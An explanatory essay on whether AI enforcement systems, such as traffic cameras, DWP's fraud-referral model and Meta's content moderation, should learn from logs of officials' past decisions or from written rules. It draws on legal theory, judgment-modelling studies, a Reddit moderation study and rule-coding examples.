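# Should AI Enforcers Learn from Officials' Past Decisions or from the Written Rules?

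## What an AI enforcer does and what it can learn from

An AI enforcer is a system that decides, or recommends, whether someone has broken a rule, whom to investigate or what sanction should follow. Police forces, welfare agencies and social media companies run such systems, usually with people checking some of the results. The builders of an AI enforcer have to decide what counts as a right answer. They can use a decision log, which is a stored record of cases and what human officials decided in each, or the text of the rule those officials were supposed to apply. The two often differ, because officials let some violations pass and fill gaps in the rules. A system that copies the officials will therefore treat some people differently from a system that applies the text.

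### Enforcers on the road, in welfare and online

Traffic cameras are the simplest case. The Halo 2.5, a fixed camera that Verra Mobility launched in Australia in October 2026, combines radar with AI and supports speed enforcement, red-light detection and number plate reading (Salivio, *Verra Mobility launches AI road safety cameras in Australia*, 2026). Speed cameras are also spreading to more American states (Rose, *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*, NPR, 2026). In Virginia, an AI camera can now lead to a mailed ticket for rolling through a stop sign (Carscoops, *Roll A Stop Sign In Virginia July 1*, 2026). A speed camera records the speed of a car with a given plate, and comparing that speed with the limit shows whether there was a violation. Somebody still has to choose how far over the limit a car must be before a ticket goes out.

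Welfare enforcement starts from less certain facts. New claimants of Universal Credit, a British benefit, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance before their first payment arrives, and some of these requests are fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, describes a model that uses the characteristics of a claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff for review, according to the legal magazine Counsel. An employee approves or declines the advance without seeing the risk score or knowing that the model referred the request. DWP also sends staff a control group of other requests, so employees can infer little from a referral alone. The model counts as an AI enforcer because it recommends whom to check, even though a person makes the decision.

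The department describes its practice more narrowly. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and the department replied that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That fits with the Advances Model only if a check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions.

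On social media, the enforcer judges posts, advertisements and accounts. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that AI systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content in the next few years, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals from users whose accounts the company has disabled. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

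### Cases, labels and a fitted function

Many AI enforcers are built with supervised learning, which produces a decision procedure from examples. Each example pairs a case with a label. The case is a list of recorded features, such as a driver's speed, the hour and the road. The label is the answer the builders want for that case, such as "ticket" or "no ticket". A training procedure searches a large family of functions for one whose outputs come close to the labels across all the examples, and the builders apply that function to new cases. When the answer is a category, the function is called a classifier. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, stress that classifiers rely on correlation, not causation. If tickets are more common at night in the examples, the classifier can use the hour to predict a ticket, even if no officer wrote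 one because of the hour.

A little arithmetic shows what the fitted function ends up containing. Suppose the function returns a probability *p* that the label is "ticket". A common training method charges a penalty of −log *p* when the label was in fact "ticket" and −log(1 − *p*) when it was not, so that confident wrong answers cost the most. Now take *n* cases with identical recorded features, of which officials ticketed *k*. The total penalty on them is

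−*k* log *p* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*),

and it is smallest when *p* = *k*/*n*. With enough data and a flexible enough function, the model returns the officials' own ticketing rate for cases of that kind. A probability is not yet a decision, so the builders must add a step that turns it into one. Usually they pick a threshold and act on every case above it.

This procedure works the same way whatever the labels mean. It can fit a function to what officers did, what happened afterwards or what a statute requires, and whoever assembles the examples chooses which.

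### Where the standard comes from

If the labels are officials' decisions, the result is a log-trained model, which builders fit to reproduce the decisions in a decision log. Its output counts as correct when it matches what the officials decided.

Builders can instead use outcome labels, which are records of what happened later, such as a rearrest or a confirmed overpayment. These sometimes avoid relying on officials' opinions, but outcomes are often recorded only for the people whom officials chose to release, stop or investigate, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. An outcome can also itself be an official's decision. DWP gives the target of its Advances Model as "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds any fuller description of the training data. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's top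 official credits the model with finding about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years "that were rejected by a DWP agent" after review. If refusals like these are added to the training data as instances of fraud, the model is learning in part what DWP staff believed about a claimant. The department's main performance figure also depends on staff decisions. DWP reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, based on what human decision makers concluded in each group.

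A rule-guided model decides from the remaining source, the text of the rule, which can enter in several ways. Programmers can code the text as logic, which works well for a rule like "over 65 mph". They can give it to a language model when it makes a decision, a technique called policy as prompt. They can also use it in training. *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a 2026 catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, includes a design in which coded rules attach a decision and a proof to each generated case, the model answers the case, and a rule grades its answer. Such a model learns from examples, as a log-trained model does, but no official decided any of them. The dispute over past decisions and written rules is therefore separate from the choice between machine learning and hand-written code.

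Companies and agencies can also pay annotators to label cases afresh, asking for either factual or normative labels. A factual label records whether an annotator thinks a feature is present, when the question doesn't mention a violation. A normative label records whether the annotator thinks the case violates a stated rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same objects differently depending on which kind of question they are asked. A builder therefore can't assume that violations worked out from factual labels will match the ones people would identify if asked directly.

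Real systems, such as Meta's, mix these sources. Meta's written Community Standards define what users may post, and the company promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that the move to AI will not change them. But before Meta lets a system make real enforcement decisions, it compares the system's choices with those of its most experienced reviewers. The training material also includes earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals, heise reports. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays Meta's statement that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, as well as complaints from employees who told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Counting mistakes requires a correct answer for every post. If senior reviewers supply that answer, a mistake is a disagreement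 with them, and the 13 percent figure cannot show whether they read the Community Standards correctly.

### Discretion, tacit norms, noise and bias

Discretion is the freedom officials have to choose whether and how to apply a rule. An officer uses it when letting a speeding driver off with a warning. Officials' choices may follow a tacit norm, an unwritten standard that they share and apply. Their choices can also contain noise, which is variation between decisions on similar cases that follows no common pattern. For example, an officer might ticket a driver on Monday for something the same officer let go on Friday. Officials' choices can also reflect bias, an error that many of them share and that runs in one direction, such as against one group.

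Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that "bias" has a different meaning in machine learning from the common one. In machine learning, it often refers to the assumptions that lead a training method to prefer one function over another, and it implies no criticism.

Noise averages out over many decisions, but tacit norms and biases do not, because they are regular and common to many officials. A bias differs from a tacit norm in that it is an error, and calling it an error requires a view of what the officials should have done.

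### A speeding log worked through

Suppose the speed limit on a road is 65 mph and 1,000 drivers pass at speeds between 66 and 74. Half belong to group A and half to group B, and the two groups drive alike. Officers ticket 10 percent of group A (50 drivers) and 20 percent of group B (100 drivers). The log records every driver, including the 850 the officers let go.

A model that applies the text tickets all 1,000, because every one of them exceeded 65.

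Suppose a model is trained on the log of the officers' decisions and can infer a driver's group, either from a recorded field or from something correlated with it, such as a home address. By the arithmetic above, it estimates a ticket probability of 0.1 for drivers in group A and 0.2 for drivers in group B. If the system issues tickets at random at those rates, it issues about 50 to group A and 100 to group B, reproducing both the officers' tolerance and their disparity. If it instead issues a ticket only when the probability exceeds 0.5, it tickets nobody, and speed limits go unenforced below 75 mph. The outcomes differ only because of the rule for turning the model's probabilities into tickets, which the log does not contain.

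Finally, suppose the model cannot infer which group a driver belongs to. Its data then contain 150 tickets among 1,000 indistinguishable drivers, so it returns 0.15 for everyone.

| System | Tickets, group A (of 500) | Tickets, group B (of 500) | Agreement with the officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 50 | 100 | – |
| Model applying the text | 500 | 500 | 15% |
| Log-trained, tickets at learned rates | 50 | 100 | 75% |
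| Log-trained, tickets above one half | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Log-trained without group, tickets at learned rate | 75 | 75 | 74.5% |

The last column gives the expected share of drivers for whom the system and the officers make the same choice, but it is a poor guide. The system that never issues a ticket scores highest. The system that reproduces the officers' totals exactly scores ten points lower because it often tickets different drivers than the officers did. Nothing in the record distinguishes the 50 ticketed drivers in group A from the other 450. The officers may have seen something that no one wrote down, such as a car weaving between lanes, or their choices may have been random.

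Two patterns remain in the log. Officers mostly leave drivers alone below 75 mph, and they ticket group B twice as often as group A. The tolerance may well be a tacit norm, a shared sense that a few miles over the limit seldom merits a stop. The gap may well be bias, given that the groups drive alike. The log records both patterns in the same form, and the training procedure treats both as ticketing rates associated with certain features. Telling them apart requires information from outside the log, such as whether officers would defend each pattern in public or whether the difference in treatment reflects any difference in conduct. In this invented case, the groups drive alike by assumption, but in a real case someone would have to find out whether they do.

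### Follow the decisions, follow the text, or combine them

Supporters of having an AI enforcer follow past decisions can point to the 850 drivers whom the officers let go. Lawmakers may not have intended as many as a thousand tickets, and the officers have watched many cars pass at 70 mph. A model trained on the log learns their restraint without anyone having to describe it. On this view, the disparity is a defect to find and remove, and the rest of the log is still useful.

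People who favor following the text point first to the disparity. The limit is the same for both groups, drivers can read it on a sign, and a legislature can change it. If the tolerance is wise, officials can publish it as a rule, so that tickets start at 75 mph for everyone. The drawback is that the system tickets all 1,000 until someone does so.

The other option is to combine the two. Officials might study the log to discover the tolerance and then adopt it as a written rule. Or the AI might apply the text in clear cases and consult precedents (past cases and their decisions) in unclear ones. Any such design must specify whether text or practice takes priority when they conflict, and that choice can reintroduce the problems the designers hoped to avoid. For example, NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving cars, waives a rule violation when the human expert driver committed the same violation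 in the same scene. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examines how that waiver carries over into the labels others use to train their models. A similar waiver applied to the speeding log would excuse every driver whom an officer let go, cancelling 450 violations in group A and 400 in group B.

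## The case for learning from past decisions

Most of the arguments for training an AI enforcer on a log of past decisions are older than AI. They draw on a theory of what law is, a claim about what experienced officials know, and experiments in which simple formulas fitted to people's judgments outperformed those people. These arguments are independent, and some have stronger evidence than others.

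### The law in force is what officials do

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, set out the theory in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He asked his readers to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man wants to know what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do to him, not whether a rule follows from sound principles. Holmes largely agreed with him, and defined the law as prophecies of what courts will do in fact, "and nothing more pretentious". On this account, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make people suffer for doing or not doing certain things.

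Parts of the essay could almost describe a log-trained model. Holmes thought one generation's court reports contained nearly the whole body of the law, so lawyers could rebuild it from them if everything earlier burned. He also explained that a lawyer leaves out the fact that a client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court will act the same way whatever the client had on. In supervised learning, the hat would be a feature that does not help predict the label.

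Holmes wrote about courts, but most enforcement never reaches one. Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist, extended the idea to other officials. Legal realism was an American movement of the 1920s and 1930s which held that statutes and precedents alone leave many disputes open, so scholars have to study how officials settle them. In a passage from *The Bramble Bush* (1930), reproduced in the blog post *What Law Business is About* (2007), Llewellyn counted sheriffs, clerks and jailers as officials of the law alongside judges, and wrote, "What these officials do about disputes is, to my mind, the law itself."

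The case for training an AI enforcer on officials' past decisions depends on two premises. The first is that the law in force in a place is the pattern of what its officials do, and the second is that an enforcer should apply the law in force. If both hold, officials' decisions are the correct training labels, and the written rules are only evidence of what officials will decide. On this view, if officers let most drivers on a road pass at 70 mph, a system that tickets everyone above 65 would be applying a law that has not been in force there.

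### Officials know more than they can write down

Someone who rejects that theory of law can still want the log for the unwritten knowledge and practices it contains. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. They can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, studied police officers, teachers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These officials have too many cases, too little time and rules that are often vague or in conflict. Lipsky argued that the routines they develop to cope become, in effect, the policy the public receives. Holmes had noticed something similar in judges. He thought the root of a ruling, behind its logical form, was a weighing of competing interests, often "an inarticulate and unconscious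 judgment".

The argument is that experienced officials respond to factors that bear on whether a case deserves enforcement, including some they cannot list. A model that fits their decisions will therefore pick up standards that no drafter could have put in a rulebook. This works only if the log records the factors the officials responded to, which the speeding log might not do.

### Recovering Reddit's unwritten norms

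The discussion site Reddit is a good place to test the argument because volunteer moderators remove a great many comments from its communities, called subreddits. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) saved comments as users posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months they collected 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded messages from Reddit's moderation bot and replies to removed comments, which moderators often remove along with the original. Keeping only the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals left 2.8 million comments.

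For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments to estimate what each community would have done with comments posted elsewhere. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, which produced six groups and left four subreddits that resembled no other. Finally, they took the comments that each group would remove and used an algorithm to sort them into topics. Three people read samples from every topic and tried to name the norm that the comments broke.

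| Reach of the norm | Which comments revealed it | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-wide | At least 96 of 100 classifiers would remove them | 8 | Personal attacks, racist slurs, criticism of moderators |
| Shared by a group | Mainly classifiers in that group would remove them | 21 | Comments that only say thanks, personal anecdotes |
| Local to one subreddit | Mainly that subreddit's classifier would remove them | 15 | High-school science theories on a science forum |

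Most of these norms are not in any published rule. Moderators of AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum, removed comments that cited Wikipedia even though no written rule forbade it. The study is good evidence that a decision log can contain tacit norms and that outsiders can identify some of them.

The recovery was far from complete. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4 percent. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged, and a coin toss would score about 50 on this balanced data. For 32 of the 100 topics, the three readers could not work out which norm was involved. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also could not separate removals by people from removals by the bot, which follows word lists and other settings that moderators write. Some of the "hidden" norms may therefore be written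 down in the bot's settings.

The study also weakens the claim it seems to support, because the researchers could state the unwritten norms they found in a few words, such as "no comments that only express thanks", and moderators could publish those statements as rules. If Reddit moderators have knowledge that cannot be put into words, it is more likely to be in the 32 topics that nobody could interpret, though some of those may be noise.

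A log of past decisions can even help correct the officials' own mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used the same removals to train classifiers that caught 99 percent of violations of the site-wide norms. Paid annotators then checked a sample of what the classifiers flagged so the researchers could estimate how many violations moderators had left up.

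### Learning from reviewers and from reactions

Large platforms have used the method for years. Meta (2022) described the process for Facebook and Instagram. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A new model often has low confidence, so reviewers make the final decision. The model learns from their decisions and becomes more accurate after thousands of them. If reviewers mostly see posts the model is unsure about, most of the new labels will be for hard cases, where the reviewers' unwritten sense of the policy matters most.

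These reviewers apply Meta's written policies, so their decisions reflect both how they interpret those policies and what they know beyond them. Some of their skill also proved hard to automate. Meta gave the example of a misleading headline that becomes accurate when two words are changed. People saw the difference easily, but the technology of the time had trouble detecting it.

Language models might not need thousands of decisions if they can infer a norm from how people react to a few violations. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated world of cafés, shops and post offices. A model enters a community with a hidden norm, such as which door to use or how to queue. Breaking the norm is physically possible but earns a red X that everyone can see. The researchers made all 50 norms arbitrary so that models could not know them from training. The model acts and watches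 for 200 steps, and then in new episodes it must rely on its final written belief about the norm.

Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than obeying it. The best human performances on each norm averaged 88 percent.

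The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing behavior that went unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly assumed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the assumption only after a penalty of its own. This suggests that a language model may struggle to work out officials' standards from a decision log, because a log consists entirely of other people's cases. Supervised training avoids this particular weakness because it penalizes every mismatch with the log as the model's own error.

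### A model can be steadier than the person it copies

A model may also be more consistent than the official it learns from. An official may weigh the facts of a case in a roughly sensible way but apply that approach unevenly because of boredom, illness or distraction. A model fitted to the official's decisions may learn this approach without the unevenness. It would then make better decisions than the official, despite having learned only from the official's decisions.

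Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to check these models, not to build them. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79 percent still did better than the psychologist.

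An equation shows where the gain comes from. Let *R*ₑ measure how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ how well one can predict the psychologist's ratings. Let *G* be the correlation between those two weighted sums. The last quantity, *C*, is the correlation between the parts of the diagnosis and of the ratings that no weighted sum captures. Then

accuracy of the psychologist = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

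accuracy of the model = *G R*ₑ

so the model's advantage is

*G R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

With the average figures from the study (*G* = .68, *R*ₑ = .46, *R*ₛ = .77 and *C* = .08), the first term is about .07 and the second about .05. The model gains .07 by being consistent and loses .05 because the psychologists knew something true about how the scores combine that a weighted sum cannot express. That .05 is the closest thing to tacit knowledge in this experiment, and it was lost when the model copied the psychologists.

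Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of .35, better than the .33 of a model fitted to those averages. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so there was little left for the model to remove. But no agency can have 29 officials decide every case. A typical log contains one decision per case, made by whoever was on duty, and a model fitted to it should resemble the model of the whole panel. That model's .33 still beats the typical individual's .28, and a more flexible model might recover some of what the weighted sum loses. However, a model can also consistently repeat mistakes that officials share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share misconceptions about the information in front of them, a model of those judges will weigh it wrongly too.

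*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared five sets of judgments, including Goldberg's, and the models beat the average judge in all five. Dawes also reported a test that changes how to interpret this result. For each task, he and a colleague built 10,000 models with random weights in place of the judges' weights, keeping only the direction in which each feature should count. They also tried giving every feature equal weight.

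| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

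The figures are average correlations with the true values. Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights beat both every time. The models of judges therefore did not succeed because they captured what the judges knew about how much each feature matters. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) had already suggested that the models' advantage might come from their simple additive form.

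Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients survived, but a model using the coded features predicted survival. This suggests that, in enforcement, what officials notice and write down could be more useful than their decisions. An agency could ask its officers which facts matter and weight each one equally, without training on any past decisions.

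These results are also hard to apply to enforcement because, in all five tasks, researchers could check the judgments against an answer that the judges had not supplied. For many violations, as with the advances that DWP staff refuse, the only answer on record is an official's own finding. An agency can then show that its model is more consistent than its staff, but not that it is right more often.

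### From what officials do to what they should do

This evidence does not address the main philosophical objection, which is that facts about what officials do cannot by themselves establish what they ought to do. On the imaginary road where officers ticket group B twice as often as group A, a bad man from group B would want to know about the disparity because it affects his chance of getting a ticket. If the law is nothing more than a prophecy of what officials will do, the disparity is part of the law, and an AI enforcer that reproduces it is working correctly. By the same reasoning, Reddit's moderators would be right to remove criticism of moderators, because nearly all of them do it.

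Holmes would not have accepted this use of his theory. He separated law from morality to study law clearly, and he assumed that courts sometimes enforce bad laws. He thought it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that it dated from the time of Henry IV, and worse if the original grounds had vanished and the rule survived through "blind imitation of the past". He also did not always trust unspoken judgment, and suspected that fear of socialism had unconsciously influenced judges in Britain and America. He compared studying past practice to getting a dragon out of its cave into daylight, where people can count its teeth and then decide whether to kill it or tame it.

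The realist can reply that a model trained on logs of officials' decisions describes the policy they really follow, and nobody can reform a policy without knowing what it is. As an account of law, realism has held up fairly well. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, concludes that legal philosophy offers little room to oppose the substance of realism. *Escape from Liberalism* (1977) defends Llewellyn, the usual target of critics who found realism deficient on questions of value.

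But the reply supports studying officials' decisions more than automating them. The bad man only predicts what a court will do, while an AI enforcer helps to decide. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related criticism in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that prediction theories ignore the point of view of people who accept a rule and treat it as a reason to act. A judge who asks what the law requires, for example, is not predicting their own ruling. Llewellyn's formula is even less helpful once a machine has official authority, because whatever the machine does then counts as law, so it can no longer get the law wrong.

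A realist who wants to go further needs a moral premise. A plausible one is that people plan their lives around how officials enforce the rules, which is a reason to respect a settled practice, at least until officials announce a change. Drivers who have passed patrol cars at 70 mph for years, for example, have a fair complaint if the police suddenly start ticketing them. This premise supports keeping the officers' tolerance of slight speeding but not the disparity, since no driver has a legitimate interest in the police ticketing one group more than another.

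### Many rules fit the same decisions

Even perfectly fair and consistent decisions would leave some cases unsettled, because any finite set of decisions fits many different rules. Suppose a log describes each case with ten yes-or-no features, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of case. If the log covers 1,000 of them and officials always treated the same kind alike, 24 kinds remain undecided. Each could be decided either way, so 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, match the log but disagree about the rest. The speeding log is also incomplete. It contains no driver above 74 mph, so there is no way to tell from it whether the officers' tolerance ends at 75 or at 85.

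Different policies can also produce similar decisions in the cases a log does cover. Dawes points out that if two features are unrelated and equally variable, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of .80 with a score that counts the second double. Two officials with these opposite priorities would agree much of the time, and a model trained on a modest number of their decisions might not distinguish them.

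The realist can answer that officials also learn from a limited number of cases and still handle new ones. In practice, a learned rule has to work on new cases, and builders can test that by holding some decisions back from training. The Reddit classifiers were scored on comments they had not seen in training. In NormGym, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only from 55.3 to 51.3 percent when the researchers moved it to an unfamiliar layout.

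This answer works for new cases that resemble old ones. It fails for norms that nobody has yet had to enforce, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms. A subreddit's members might strongly object to spoilers for a television show, but if no one has ever posted one there, the moderators have never removed one. The classifier will still return a probability for the first spoiler, and the moderators cannot tell from that number whether it reflects their standards or the assumptions of the training method.

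## The case for working from the written rules

If a subreddit bans spoilers in writing, its members can learn about the ban before they post, and an AI system can apply it to the first spoiler that appears. But the main argument for written rules is about what officials owe the people they judge, and it would hold even if a model trained on past decisions predicted every official perfectly.

### Rules that people can know in advance

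Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made this argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king, Rex, who keeps failing to make law. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists Rex's eight failures. Rex decides each issue as it comes up, without rules. He keeps his rules secret, backdates them, or makes them unintelligible, contradictory or impossible to obey. He changes them so often that nobody can plan around them. He also announces rules that differ from the ones his officials enforce.

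Each failure has a matching principle. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, and official action should match the declared rule. The rule of law is the ideal that officials should use their power within a framework of public norms, not according to their own preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), later attempts to define its formal side mostly build on these principles.

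A model trained on the speeding log repeats two of Rex's failures. Its decisions do not match the declared rule, because the sign shows 65 mph but the model tickets drivers at the officers' rates. The standard it does apply is secret, since it is a fitted function that nobody has published and perhaps nobody could put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws guide both citizens in what to do and officials in how to respond when citizens don't do it. A secret law can still guide officials, just as the fitted function gives the ticketing system complete instructions without giving drivers any guidance.

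Fuller thought there could be no rational ground for a moral duty to obey a rule that the government keeps secret, and concluded that a ruler who completely fails to meet any one of the eight conditions has not made law at all. Pomona College's course notes, *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), reject that conclusion because a state can have laws that nobody has a moral duty to obey. But they accept that the rule of law depends on the eight conditions, and this weaker claim is enough for the case against secret enforcement standards. People can't plan around a standard they don't know. Fuller added that judging someone by an unpublished law shows indifference to their ability to direct their own life.

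However, Fuller thought that past practice also counts where no announced rule applies. In a passage that DBx (2021) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, he wrote that a government must then honor the expectations people have reasonably formed from how it handled such situations before. This principle would help a Reddit user whose moderators suddenly punish something that they have always allowed and no rule forbids. It would be less help to a driver who has gone past patrol cars at 70 mph for years, because an announced rule covers that situation.

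The common law is a harder case for Fuller's side. English judges built much of the law out of earlier decisions, and many people regard the result as a model of legality. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people can often follow principles in action better than they can express them, which is close to Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge. But judges in important cases publish their reasons, so lawyers can work out the principle and argue about it, whereas the speeding log contains only "ticket" or "no ticket". Even though judges published their reasons, Jeremy Bentham complained that the common law was the arbitrary rule of "Judge & Co".

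None of this guarantees that the rules are good. A government can draft an oppressive law clearly, publish it and apply it evenly, as critics of Fuller say South Africa did under apartheid. An AI enforcer that works from the text of such a law will carry it out faithfully.

### Who may set the standard

Another argument is democratic. Voters can remove the legislators who set a speed limit, but they have no similar control over the patrol officers who decide that 74 mph is acceptable. An agency that trains a model on those officers' decisions makes their tolerance the effective limit wherever the model operates, although no legislature voted for that limit. The objection holds even if 75 mph would be a better limit. On this view, an officer who thinks so should try to persuade the legislature.

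The argument is strongest where a legislature has set a precise standard. Modern statutes often set only a framework and leave agencies to work out the details, so officials may have the legislature's permission to develop standards. Legislators may also know that officers ignore minor speeding and accept it. In both cases, though, someone has to show that the legislature permitted or approved the practice, which can't be done from the log of past decisions.

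The democratic argument hardly applies to social media, since users did not elect the people who write Meta's Community Standards. Users can still complain if moderators depart from the published rules, but that complaint rests on Fuller's principles rather than on democracy.

### Coding a rule as logic

The builders of an AI enforcer that follows the written rules need a way to get from the text to a decision. One way is to translate the rules into logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions, in the form "A if B and C".

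The Act's first subsection covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country. In slightly condensed notation, the program's version looks like this:

```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, section_1_1) if
    born_in_uk(X) and
    born_on(X, Date) and
    on_or_after_commencement(Date) and
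    has_qualifying_parent(X, Date)

has_qualifying_parent(X, Date) if
    parent(Z, X) and british_citizen(Z, Date)

has_qualifying_parent(X, Date) if
    parent(Z, X) and settled_in_uk(Z, Date)
```

X and Z stand for any two people. The program works backwards from the conclusion it has to establish, checking each condition in turn. It checks some conditions by applying further rules, and others by looking up stored data, doing a calculation or asking the user.

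In one example, a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, four months after the Act took effect, so the program requires information about his parents. The user names William as the father. Just before the Act took effect, William was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with a right to live in Britain, and another section made such people British citizens. After checking that Peter has not died or lost citizenship, the program concludes that he is a citizen under section 1(1), without relying on officials' decisions about earlier applicants. If the user asks why a particular fact is needed or how the program reached a conclusion, the program displays the rule it is using.

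The translation took some trial and error. The third subsection, for example, applies to people who are not citizens under the first two, so the program had to record which subsection had made someone a citizen. Writing the program also exposed a gap in the law. The Act treats an abandoned newborn found in the UK as a citizen unless someone shows that the child doesn't qualify, but it does not cover the case where the parents turn up later and neither was a citizen or settled. Sergot and colleagues suggested that drafters could use such programs to test rules before they come into force.

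Vague terms remain a problem. When a rule depends on "good character", the program gives a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Facts can be a problem too, since the 1986 program relied on whatever its user typed. A later version of the same subsection, hosted on the SWI-Prolog website, is written in a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into Prolog. Its vocabulary includes a person "authorised to determine fatherhood".

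### Giving the rule to a language model

Most rules about online speech are harder to code than a nationality law, because no programmer can list every wording that counts as an insult. With policy as prompt, a language model judges the wording instead. Someone writes a policy, usually with a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples. Software then gives the model the policy and the case together, and the model returns a decision, sometimes with its reasoning. A separate system or a person decides what action to take.

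A classifier trained on logs of past decisions estimates P(violation | case), the probability of a violation given the case. A model given the written policy in its prompt estimates P(violation | policy, case). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common.

Suppose a gaming forum bans posts about cheating software but makes an exception for complaints about cheaters. A player posts that three opponents used aiming software. The exception covers this post, so a model that reads the rules should leave it up. If the moderators delete the exception, the model should treat the same post as a violation from its next decision. A classifier trained on the forum's earlier removals would keep allowing the post until the moderators had collected new examples and retrained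 it.

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, argued for working from the written rules in a talk at Harvard that Iyer (2024) published as *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*. Willner thinks platforms fail mainly at sorting posts, whatever values they choose. At Facebook, 12 full-time employees had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. When Willner's team asked them to decide separately which material to report, they agreed only about 40 percent of the time.

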